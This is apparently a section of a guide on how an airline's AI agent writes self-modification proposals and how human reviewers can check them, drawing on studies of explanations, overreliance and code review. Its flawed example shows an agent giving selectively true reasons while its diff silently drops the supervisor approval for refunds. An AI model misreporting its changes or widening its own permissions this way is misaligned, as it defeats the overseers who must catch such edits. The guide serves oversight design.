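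## Writing reasons that inform the reviewer instead of persuading

A proposal has to give reasons for the change, and the agent usually writes them. The airline's agent could write that four of 200 randomly chosen cancellations were unwanted. That might lead the reviewer to approve the rule, and it can help them judge whether the rule is a good one. The agent could instead write that "customers deserve to stay in control of their bookings". Few reviewers would disagree, and they might approve the rule for that reason, but it gives them no information about whether the rule works.

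### What an explanation can be for

Researchers have studied this difference in recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products and often explain their suggestions. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, by Tintarev and Masthoff, lists seven aims an explanation can have. The airline's agent could write a sentence for each.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example from the airline's agent |
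|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "This proposal comes from the nightly review of conversations." |
| Scrutability | Let people correct the system | "If the passenger did ask for one of these cancellations, mark it here." |
| Trust | Make people more confident in the system | "The airline has kept 18 of this agent's last 20 rules." |
| Effectiveness | Help people make good decisions | "33 of 200 test conversations improved and 17 got worse." |
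| Persuasiveness | Convince people to accept | "Customers deserve to stay in control of their bookings." |
| Efficiency | Help people decide faster | "The change adds one line and removes nothing." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Here is a short summary before the details." |

Persuading a reader and helping them decide well can conflict. A persuasive explanation succeeds whenever the reader accepts the recommendation, but an effective one should sometimes lead them to refuse it. Persuasion may be acceptable when a shop recommends a product, but it defeats the purpose of a review.

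Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. With plainly written reasons, the reviewer approves 48 of the good proposals (80%) and 12 of the bad ones (30%). With more persuasive reasons, they approve 54 of the good ones (90%) and 16 of the bad ones (40%). Total approvals rise from 60 to 70, but the reviewer is no better at telling good proposals from bad, because the difference between the two approval rates is still 50 percentage points.

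### Comparing the first impression with a full inspection

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a way to measure whether an explanation informs people or oversells the item. They tested it on a system that recommends books:

1. A person reads the explanation and rates how much they would like the book.
2. The person finds out more about the book. Reading it would take too long, so they read online reviews instead.
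3. The person rates the book again.

The measure is the first rating minus the second. A positive result means the explanation made the book seem better than it later did, and a negative result means it made the book seem worse. If the explanation was informative, the two ratings should be close.

The results depended on the style of explanation. A bar chart of how similar readers had rated a book led people to overestimate it. Five years earlier, Herlocker and colleagues had found that people were most likely to want to see a film when the explanation was a chart of this kind, so a very persuasive style was also misleading. Another style listed books that the person had rated highly and that had influenced the recommendation. According to Tintarev and Masthoff (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, Bilgic and Mooney found no significant result for how well this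 style helped people judge.

The average difference can hide large errors. If explanations make one book seem three points too good and another three points too bad, the average difference is zero. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the two ratings were correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff average the size of each change and look at its direction separately.

They used this version in an experiment with digital cameras. Each of 47 people rated four cameras after reading a short explanation, then rated them again after reading Amazon reviews, both times on a scale from 1 to 7.

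| Explanation | How good people thought it was | Average change in the camera's rating | First ratings of "no opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of other people's ratings | 2.83 | 1.77 | 23.9% |
| Price, brand and type of camera | 2.38 | 1.14 | 16.7% |
| The three features that mattered most to that person | 3.27 | 1.88 | 1.6% |

People liked the personalised explanations significantly more than the standard list of price, brand and type, and nearly always felt able to form an opinion. But their opinions were less accurate by this measure. People also preferred personalised explanations in the 2008 study, which used films, but these were no more effective than the others. So the airline shouldn't choose a writing style by asking reviewers which one they like.

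The second rating can be wrong, though. About 88% of the cameras' Amazon ratings were good, so the reviews may have made every camera look better than it was. Tintarev and Masthoff later ran an experiment in which people watched short films instead of reading about them. This time, ratings changed least with the least informative explanation, which only showed whether the film was on a top-50 list. They changed by 1.09 points, compared with 1.69 and 1.78 for the other two explanations. But 29% of the first ratings with this explanation were "no opinion", and many of the others were near the middle of the scale. A vague explanation can do well on this measure because a rating of 4 can change by at most 3 points, while a rating of 1 can change by 6.

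### Using the measure on proposals

The airline could try the same method on a sample of proposals before the reviewer makes the real decision:

1. The reviewer reads only the agent's reasons. They choose "approve", "reject" or "can't tell", and estimate the chance that the new rule would be an improvement.
2. The reviewer inspects everything else, including the diff, the test results, the counterexamples and the rollback plan.
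3. The reviewer decides and estimates again.
4. Somebody subtracts the second estimate from the first and counts the changed decisions.

Suppose the reviewer reads that customers deserve to stay in control and puts the chance that the proposed rule is an improvement at 90%. They then learn that in a replay of 150 passengers' cases, three passengers missed a refund deadline, and they lower the estimate to 60%. The reasons in the proposal had left the estimate 30 percentage points too high.

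One proposal isn't enough to judge the agent's writing, because the reviewer may have changed their mind for some other reason. Over 40 proposals, the reviewer might approve 30 on the reasons alone, then reject eight of those after inspection and approve two that they had first rejected. If the inspection was right, the reasons would have led to the wrong decision in ten cases, and in eight of those they made the change look better than it was. The airline should count "can't tell" separately, so that the agent gains nothing by being vague.

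The method has two weaknesses. If the agent also chose the test cases, the reasons and the inspection could miss the same fault, and the difference would be zero. The reviewer may also stick to their first estimate, which would make the reasons look more accurate than they are. To avoid the second problem, the airline could have one person judge the reasons and another inspect the proposal without reading them. It would then need more proposals, because two people can disagree even when the reasons are accurate.

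### How true statements can mislead

An agent can oversell its rule without lying, by selecting facts that favour the rule. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, tested the effect of selection on 129 people choosing films. In each task, a participant chose among three films they hadn't seen, which software had ranked by how much the participant would probably like them. In most tasks, each film came with four short comments from real reviews, such as "action-packed" or "predictable".

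In the neutral version, every film had two positive and two negative comments. In the others, one film had three or four positive comments, or three or four negative ones. The table shows how often people chose each film when the comments about it changed.

| Film | Neutral comments | Mostly or only positive | Mostly or only negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle | 28% | 42% | 30% |
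| Worst match | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Balog and colleagues emphasise that negative comments cut choices of the best match by 9% and positive ones raised choices of the worst match by 19%. These are relative changes, equal to about 3 and 6 percentage points, so either could be due to chance. The contrast between positive and negative comments is more convincing. People chose the worst match 38% of the time with positive comments and 21% with negative ones.

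Nobody watched the films, so the study can't show that people ended up with films they disliked. The ranking may also have been poor, since people shown neutral comments chose the worst match slightly more often than the middle one. But the selection of comments clearly affected which film people chose. The effect tended to be larger when the comments appeared as a list with thumbs up or down than as ordinary sentences.

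The airline's agent could be similarly selective. It could write that its rule prevents unwanted cancellations, that passengers have complained about them, that the change is short and that the airline can restore the old text. All four statements could be true and pass a check for false descriptions, but a reviewer who read only these would learn nothing about refund deadlines.

Wording also matters when the underlying facts stay the same. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, July 2026) studies explanations as *nudges*, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. In two experiments, 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel from four that suited their preferences. Two of the four had an environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or a certificate. A language model wrote the explanations,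 which described the greener options in one of four ways.

| What the explanation contained | People who chose a greener option |
|---|---|
| Only how the item suited the person's preferences | 51% |
| The environmental feature as well, stated plainly | 54% |
| The feature, worded as a benefit | 69% |
| The feature, with a statement that others had chosen the item for it | 67% |

Stating the feature plainly didn't significantly change people's choices, but both kinds of persuasive wording did. People rated all three explanations that mentioned the feature as more useful than the one that didn't, by a similar amount, so it wasn't possible to tell from the ratings which explanations had changed their choices. The benefit wording also made the choice feel easier. An airline that asked its reviewers whether the agent's reasons were useful could also miss the reasons' persuasive effect.

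These choices were hypothetical and had no right answer, so persuasion didn't necessarily make them worse. The benefit wording may have informed some people, since not everyone knows what a hotel's environmental certificate means. The statements about other customers are more worrying, because the researchers checked the explanations against the packaging claim or certificate, and neither could show why other guests had booked a hotel. If the airline's agent writes that "most airlines already ask first", the reviewer should be able to see where that came from.

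Describing consequences doesn't always cause overselling. In *Concentrating on the Impact*, Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023) had 114 people rate a recipe or an apartment from an explanation, then again from a full description, without knowing it was the same item. On a five-point scale, the first rating averaged only 0.2 points higher than the second when the explanation emphasised good consequences, and 0.3 points lower when it listed features. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, but the results give no reason to ban consequences from a proposal. The reviewer needs to know that the rule would prevent about 40 unwanted cancellations a month, which is a consequence they can check.

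### Why explanations can lead people to accept mistakes

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Explanations might reduce it, because a bad recommendation should come with a bad explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw an AI model's recommended answer and its confidence in that answer. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the review or gave a short argument for the answer.

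The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies had often used an AI that was much more accurate than people, which can make persuasion look like good judgement. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations that persuaded people to accept every answer would have raised their accuracy to 87%. If 90 of an agent's 100 proposals are good, persuasive reasons could likewise make the reviewer right more often by getting all 100 approved, but the review would then catch none of the bad ones.

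In the new experiments, people helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

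Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, its explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. If so, an explanation does less damage when the reviewer knows the subject. This is another reason to give the airline's proposal to someone who deals with cancellations every day.

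Better explanations, written by the researchers themselves, didn't solve the problem. They showed the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

These were short tasks for paid online workers, and a reviewer with more time and responsibility might be harder to sway. But the airline's reviewer has to rely more on what the agent selects, because reading 2,000 conversations isn't feasible, whereas a participant could read a whole beer review in seconds.

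### Reasons that the reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, an AI might call a film review positive because of its cheerful opening and highlight those sentences. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader can't tell from it that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

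Fok and Weld contrast this with a maze. If an AI only answers that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a route.

A good check is valuable even if the AI is usually wrong. Suppose people can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solve the problem themselves when it isn't. Their accuracy is then

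a + (1 − a) × h,

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the problems the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time, the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld compiled results on 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people check the AI's recommendation, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. They did not do better in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, are less clear, because people also did better than either alone when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation.

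This pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove the argument. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. Many of the 24 tasks also used an AI far more accurate than people, which makes it hard for people to improve on its answers. And five tasks is a small number, especially since a maze differs from a prediction about crime in many ways besides whether the explanations allow checking.

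An explanation can also help by revealing an obvious mistake, even if it doesn't prove the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept this, but think such cases are rare because a wrong answer often has a plausible explanation. A correct answer can also have a bad explanation, so a reviewer who rejects a rule because of one weak reason may reject a good rule.

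Quoted passages seemed to help people in the studies by Worledge and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, which is consistent with the argument. But neither study tested the argument directly, and the benefit didn't last in the study by Jain and colleagues.

The agent's account of its own thinking matters less when a self-modification proposal also gives evidence the reviewer can check. The airline's agent may be wrong about why it cancelled a booking, but if it also points to the line in the conversation where the passenger asked only for a price, the reviewer can see that the cancellation was unwanted. Accuracy about motives still matters if an attacker may be behind the proposal, because a change can serve another purpose even when the reason given for it is true and checkable.

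A claim that one rule is the best needs more evidence than a claim that it works. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing only the route to that exit doesn't help much, because the person can't see how long the other routes are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. The airline's reviewer likewise needs results for the narrower rule, which covers only cancellations with a fee, to judge whether "any cancellation" is better.

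The agent should keep its forecasts separate from its findings. The reviewer can't check a forecast against any record, and may mistake it for an established fact if it is mixed in with findings.

### Rules for writing the reasons

The following rules apply these findings to the airline's proposal. The figures come from the earlier examples.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Link each claim to a record that could prove it wrong | "Unwanted cancellations are a serious problem." | "Of 200 cancellations picked at random, 4 were unwanted. Open all 200, with the 4 marked." |
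| Give the losses with the gains | "Testing shows a clear improvement." | "Of 200 test conversations, 33 improved and 17 got worse. Open the 50 that changed." |
| Compare the rule with its alternatives | "This is the best way to stop unwanted cancellations." | "This rule would prevent about 40 unwanted cancellations a month and add 1,960 questions. The fee-only rule would prevent 25 and add 675." |
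| State confidence in each forecast | "Passengers won't mind the extra question." | "No passenger has seen the question yet. There is an 80% chance that fewer than 5% will leave before answering." |
| Leave out appeals | "Customers deserve to stay in control of their bookings." | "The agent would wait for the customer's answer before it cancels." |
| Leave out praise | "This simple, elegant safeguard reflects best practice." | "The change adds seven words to version 14 of the cancellation instructions." |

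A link alone doesn't satisfy the first rule. If the agent linked only to the four bad conversations, the reviewer could confirm that the fault exists but not how common it is. The reviewer might still become more confident, as people in the study by Recchia and colleagues did after looking for evidence about an AI's answer. With links to all 200 conversations, the reviewer can open a few of the other 196 and see whether somebody missed an unwanted cancellation. Each link should lead to the relevant line, because a reviewer who has to search a long conversation probably won't check many.

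Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the agent is right. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their AI's confidence scores because the originals were inaccurate. After the adjustment, the AI was wrong on one of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and on seven of the other 25. The airline could print the agent's record beside each figure, for example "80%, but only 12 of this agent's last 20 forecasts at 80% came true". Reviewers can still use accurate figures as a shortcut. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants accepted anything above a fixed level of confidence, so they would miss the AI's most confident mistakes.

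Even without appeals and praise, the agent could still bias its reasons by choosing which figures to include. The airline should therefore decide in advance which figures every proposal must contain, such as how often the fault occurs, how many test conversations improved and worsened, and how much the rule would burden passengers. Software can reject a proposal with a missing figure or a broken link. A second model could flag persuasive wording, but the agent should rewrite it and the software should keep the original. An unusually insistent request might be a sign that an attacker's instructions have reached the agent.

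For the airline's rule, the agent's reasons are useful mainly as a guide to the evidence. Without them, the reviewer might not know which fault the agent is trying to fix or which of thousands of conversations to open. Leaving the reasons out might be sensible if the reviewer could examine everything relevant in a minute, since people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence.

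A plain account could also make a good rule look weaker than it is, and a reviewer with many proposals might give it too little attention. Comparing first impressions with full inspections can reveal this too. If reviewers often reject proposals on the reasons alone but approve them after inspection, the airline should find out which facts changed their minds and require the agent to include them.

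## A complete proposal, and how a reviewer works through it

The table below shows the airline agent's proposal on one page, in the order the reviewer reads it. Software supplies the diff, the counts and links to the records, and the agent writes the forecasts, the alternatives and the last row. The rule differs from the one the agent first proposed because the search for counterexamples found a problem that an exception might fix.

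| Part | Text of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Decision asked for | Approve a seven-day trial on 10% of traffic, or about 47 cancellations. Full use needs a second decision. |
| Exact change | **Cancellation instructions, version 14** (the agent sees these in every conversation). Present text: "When a customer asks to cancel, cancel the booking and explain the refund." Add: "Confirm with the customer before any cancellation. If a refund deadline is less than ten minutes away, cancel first and tell the customer at once." **Refund skill, version 6.** Present text: "Cancel the booking, then explain the refund. Ask a supervisor before paying it." New text: "Follow the cancellation instructions, then explain the refund. Ask a supervisor before paying it." |
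| Evidence | Of 200 random cancellations, 4 were unwanted, or about 40 a month (range 10 to 100). On 200 held-out conversations, 33 improved and 17 got worse, a gain of 8 points (range 1.2 to 14.8). In 50 conversations where the passenger only asked a question, unwanted cancellations fell from 20 to 3. Deleting the present line instead reduced them only to 19. All these tests used the rule without the exception. |
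| Counterexamples | Without the exception, 3 of 150 random cancellations ended worse, or about 40 a month (range 14 to 114). In all three, the passenger asked less than ten minutes before a refund deadline and answered after it. With the exception, none of 150 new cases ended worse, which is still compatible with up to 40 a month. |
| Side effects | In 300 conversations about other subjects, the rule changed about 21 outcomes. About 1,880 passengers a month who have clearly asked to cancel will have to confirm. Forecasts: fewer than 5% of passengers leave before answering (80% likely), and the call centre gets no more than 60 extra calls in the first month of full use (70% likely). |
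| Undo plan | Software can restore both old texts within a minute, without a new approval. It does so if three passengers miss a refund deadline because of the question, or if one loses a ticket halfway through a rebooking. It cannot restore a lost refund, so the airline would pay the difference. |
| Alternatives | Ask only when there is a fee: prevents 25 unwanted cancellations a month and adds 675 questions. Let passengers reverse a cancellation within an hour: untested. Change nothing: about 40 unwanted cancellations a month continue. |
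| What the agent does not know | How real passengers will react, since none has seen the question. Whether the gain of 8 points holds with the exception. Whether passengers close to a deadline ask more questions than others. |

About 80 cancellations a month happen in the last ten minutes before a refund deadline. If 2% of them are unwanted, as in the random sample, the exception will let through about two unwanted cancellations a month and avoid around 40 missed deadlines. That looks worthwhile. But the true number of unwanted cancellations could be higher than two, because a passenger with eight minutes left may well ask "can I still get my money back?", which is the sort of question the agent misreads.

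The trial won't settle this, because only about two of its 47 cancellations will fall in those ten minutes. Before full use, the airline would have to replay many past cancellations from just before a deadline.

The agent could easily write more than a page, but the extra material may not help the reviewer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people received more detailed AI advice or explanations in ordinary language. These changed how often people followed correct advice, but didn't detectably improve their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases.

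### A flawed proposal for the same change

Suppose the agent had submitted this instead:

> The agent sometimes cancels bookings that customers want to keep. Asking first fixes this. In testing, unwanted cancellations fell by 85% (see three examples). The change adds one sentence to the cancellation instructions and updates the refund skill to match. It is fully reversible.

The diff underneath contains two edits:

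| File | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation instructions | Nothing | "Confirm with the customer before any cancellation." |
| Refund skill | "Cancel the booking, then explain the refund. Ask a supervisor before paying it." | "Follow the cancellation instructions, then explain the refund and pay it." |

Almost everything here is true. A drop from 20 to 3 is 85%, and the refund skill now matches the cancellation instructions. But the agent gives no sample size and leaves out the cases that went badly. Under the change, it would also no longer need a supervisor's approval to pay refunds.

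Automatic checks might miss the last of these. If the supervisor's approval exists only as a sentence in the refund skill, a program that compares permission settings will find no difference.

### The reviewer's procedure

A reviewer could work through either version in five steps:

1. **Judge the problem.** Before the page opens, software shows the subject of the proposal, the number of unwanted cancellations in the random sample and a few of the conversations. The reviewer writes a sentence or two on whether this needs fixing and how they would fix it.
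2. **Read the whole diff.** For every sentence the change removes, the reviewer finds out where its content went.
3. **Open some records at random.** These should include conversations that the agent didn't highlight.
4. **Read the agent's reasons and check one claim.** The best one to check is the claim that would change the decision if it were false.
5. **Decide and record why.** The reviewer notes which fact settled the matter, and whether their view changed after the first step.

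With the flawed proposal, the reviewer has trouble at the first step because the agent hasn't attached a random sample. They can't tell whether the fault affects 40 passengers a month or one. The 85% figure doesn't help, since a fall from 7 to 1 is almost the same percentage as a fall from 1,000 to 150.

In the second step, the reviewer finds the problem with the refund edit. "Cancel the booking" has become "follow the cancellation instructions", as the summary led the reviewer to expect. But "Ask a supervisor before paying it" is gone, and nothing replaces it. The agent may have lost the sentence while rewording the skill, as the models in Chen's experiments lost expert knowledge, or an attacker may have wanted it removed. The reviewer can stop the edit without knowing which happened, but should tell whoever handles security.

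Opening records at random is a poor way to find the missing bad cases. A reviewer who opens ten of the 150 replayed cancellations has only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the three that ended worse. The reviewer can find them faster by noticing that all three linked examples are successes and asking for the list of conversations that got worse. Random records are more useful for checking labels. If one record in five had the wrong label, ten records would include at least one mislabeled record 89% of the time.

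In the sound proposal, the reviewer might check the claim about the 21 changed outcomes in other conversations. The page doesn't show whether those changes were good or bad, and if many were bad, even a trial might be unwise.

The reviewer then has four choices:

- **Approve** if the evidence covers the exact wording and the remaining risk is acceptable in full use.
- **Trial** if the remaining doubts are about how real passengers will behave, and the airline can make up for any harm.
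- **Return** if a missing fact could change the decision.
- **Reject** if the reviewer would refuse the change even if every claim in the proposal were true.

The sound proposal should get its trial, as long as the 21 changes turn out to be harmless. Full approval would be premature because the main test didn't include the exception. In the flawed version, the reviewer should return the confirmation rule with a request for the missing figures and reject the refund edit, which shouldn't come through this channel.

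A recorded reason helps the agent revise the proposal and helps the next person who reviews a similar one. An agent that reads "Returned: no list of worsened cases" knows what to fix, but one that reads "needs work" may just polish the wording.

### Whether it helps to judge the problem first

The first step is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them and then decide whether to change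 it.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

So the forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs made no significant difference. The three designs also didn't differ significantly from one another. The study is therefore evidence for slowing people down in some way, but only weak evidence for making them commit to an answer.

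More recent work gives a better reason to put the records before the agent's reasons. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. For each product, people read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in one order or the other. They rated the product twice, once after the summary and once after the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries so that some contradicted the reviews.

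On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's opinions towards it by about 0.9 points when it came first, but only about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, although it had moved their opinions more than the reviews had in about 28%.

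These were opinions about cameras and dog leashes, with no right answer, so the study can't show that reading the reviews first led to better judgements. It does suggest that a reviewer who starts with the agent's account may be swayed without noticing. But people who read the summary first still changed their minds when the reviews contradicted it, so the danger is greatest for a reviewer who reads the agent's reasons and never reads the records.

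Committing to a view doesn't stop advice from influencing people either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment, saw an AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. Moving halfway can be sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. But the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, which doesn't suggest that the experts were weighing its assessment carefully.

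A more thorough arrangement is to have the person and the AI judge independently, then combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with letting the person decide after seeing the AI's recommendation, using ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. Combining independent judgements was more accurate. For an important rule, the airline could ask a second employee to judge the problem from the records, without seeing the proposal.

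The evidence is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors' diagnoses, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted an AI first and 82% when they consulted it after forming their own view, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The AI alone scored 87% in that trial, compared with 75% for clinicians who had only conventional resources. When an AI is that much better than the person, sticking to their own first view can leave the person with a worse answer. The airline's agent may have more information than its reviewer about what happens in conversations, but it has no similar track record in judging its own rules, so I would not expect the same result here.

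Software can enforce this order by hiding the AI's assessment until the reviewer has completed their own. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a document-evaluation tool that does this. It then shows the two assessments side by side, with the passages that support the AI's conclusions, and logs any objections. They demonstrated the tool on a research paper but didn't test whether it improves people's decisions.

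### Whether a checklist helps

Experiments on code review suggest that a short instruction may do as much good as a long checklist of the five steps. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, a code change with two security flaws. One flaw put sensitive information in an error message, and the other used an outdated method to protect passwords.

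Among reviewers given no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. When the researchers asked reviewers to focus on security, the figures were 46% and 61%. Two other groups got the same instruction and a checklist, but did not find significantly more flaws, even when the checklist was tailored to the change they were reviewing. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped.

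The airline could therefore put one sentence at the top of the form: "Look for passengers who would lose money, and for anything the agent could now do without asking." It would direct reviewers to the missing refund deadlines and the missing supervisor. It might also cause false alarms. Every reviewer in the experiment read flawed code, so we can't tell from it how often a warning makes people object to a sound change.

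*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary checklist with a guided one, in which software took reviewers through the steps. The 67 developers in the study, mostly new to code review, each reviewed one small change and two large ones.

| Kind of help | Defects found | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
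| None | 7.0% | 51 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 52 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Guided checklist | 7.3% | 82 minutes | 53 minutes |

The researchers found no strong overall effect. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with one of the large changes, and the guided checklist with the small change. But everybody missed so many defects that the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit.

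Adding more questions can also backfire. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, and some of the plans had planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

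The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but only its difference from the "what if" group was significant. Doing both exercises was no better. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no exercise. This evidence gives the airline little reason to add either question to its form.

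The order of edits in the diff probably deserves more attention. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that reviewers focus disproportionately on the files they see first. In the flawed proposal, the refund edit came second, after the confirmation rule. Software should put edits that mention money, approval or personal data at the top, whatever order the agent chose.

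### What the procedure costs

Forming a view first may take little extra time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that radiologists who had to make a provisional decision before seeing an AI's output spent no longer on the task than those who saw it from the start, though they considered the AI's advice less useful. The guided checklist took longer, but its average of 82 minutes partly reflects a few very slow reviewers, since the median rose much less.

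Reading the records is likely to take most of the reviewer's time. If the whole procedure takes 20 minutes, 60 proposals a month would take 20 hours, and ten would take a little over three. The airline has time for this procedure only if it has already sorted its proposals.

Reviewers may also dislike the procedure. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy mental effort gained the most from being forced to think, but they also preferred getting the suggestion immediately.

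Preferences are a poor guide in the other direction too. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, although the group that did it accepted the most faulty plans. If the airline let its reviewers design the form, they might well remove the first step and keep something less useful. But the airline can't ignore their dislike of the first step, because a reviewer who resents it will type "yes, a problem" every time.

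Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing designs for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For the airline, those cases would be the proposals that go to a person one at a time.

### A short form for minor changes

A proposal to correct an airport's name doesn't need a page of evidence. Requiring a full form could even do harm. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that checklists help with complex code reviews but may make people worse at simple ones.

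For changes like this, the short form can leave out the alternatives, the forecasts, the search for counterexamples and the reviewer's opening judgement. One sentence is enough for the reason. The form should still contain:

- the complete diff, made by software, with the version it started from
- a list of every file the change touches
- the result of the fixed safety cases
- the way to undo the change

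The short form is for changes that the airline already reviews in batches, such as spelling corrections in standard replies, as long as they touch nothing else. The agent shouldn't choose which form applies, just as it shouldn't sort the proposals. The number of altered words shouldn't decide it either, since the edit that let the agent pay refunds without approval removed only a six-word sentence.

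## Measuring whether reviewers judge the proposals well

An airline that adopts a proposal form will want to know whether the form helps its reviewers make better decisions. Approval rate, time per review and reviewer satisfaction are easy to measure, but all three can improve without the decisions getting any better.

### What the easy measures miss

The approval rate depends on the proposals as well as the reviewer, so a fall from 88% to 78% may mean only that the agent submitted worse proposals.

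Companies often report review speed instead. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an AI code reviewer that shortened reviews in an experiment with over 200 engineers, and Adams and colleagues report that Meta's automated system cut median review time by 35%. Faster reviews save money, but reviews also get faster when reviewers stop reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A company that rewarded short times would therefore have favored the reviews that missed the defect. This doesn't prove that slower checking catches more defects, because some of the extra time probably went into repairing them.

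Participants' confidence was no better as a guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

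*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking answers from a web-browsing agent. The display listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve people judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

People liked the new display's links and lists, felt more confident, and took less time when they found an error (230 seconds, compared with 271). Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

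### Two rejection rates and d′

With *seeded proposals*, which contain a known fault and appear among the real ones, the airline knows in advance which proposals are bad. It then calculates two rates:

- *H*, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects
- *F*, the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects

Returning a proposal can count as a rejection if the reviewer names the fault. H − F equals the approval rate for good proposals minus the approval rate for bad ones.

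The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", compares the same two rates after converting them to z-scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

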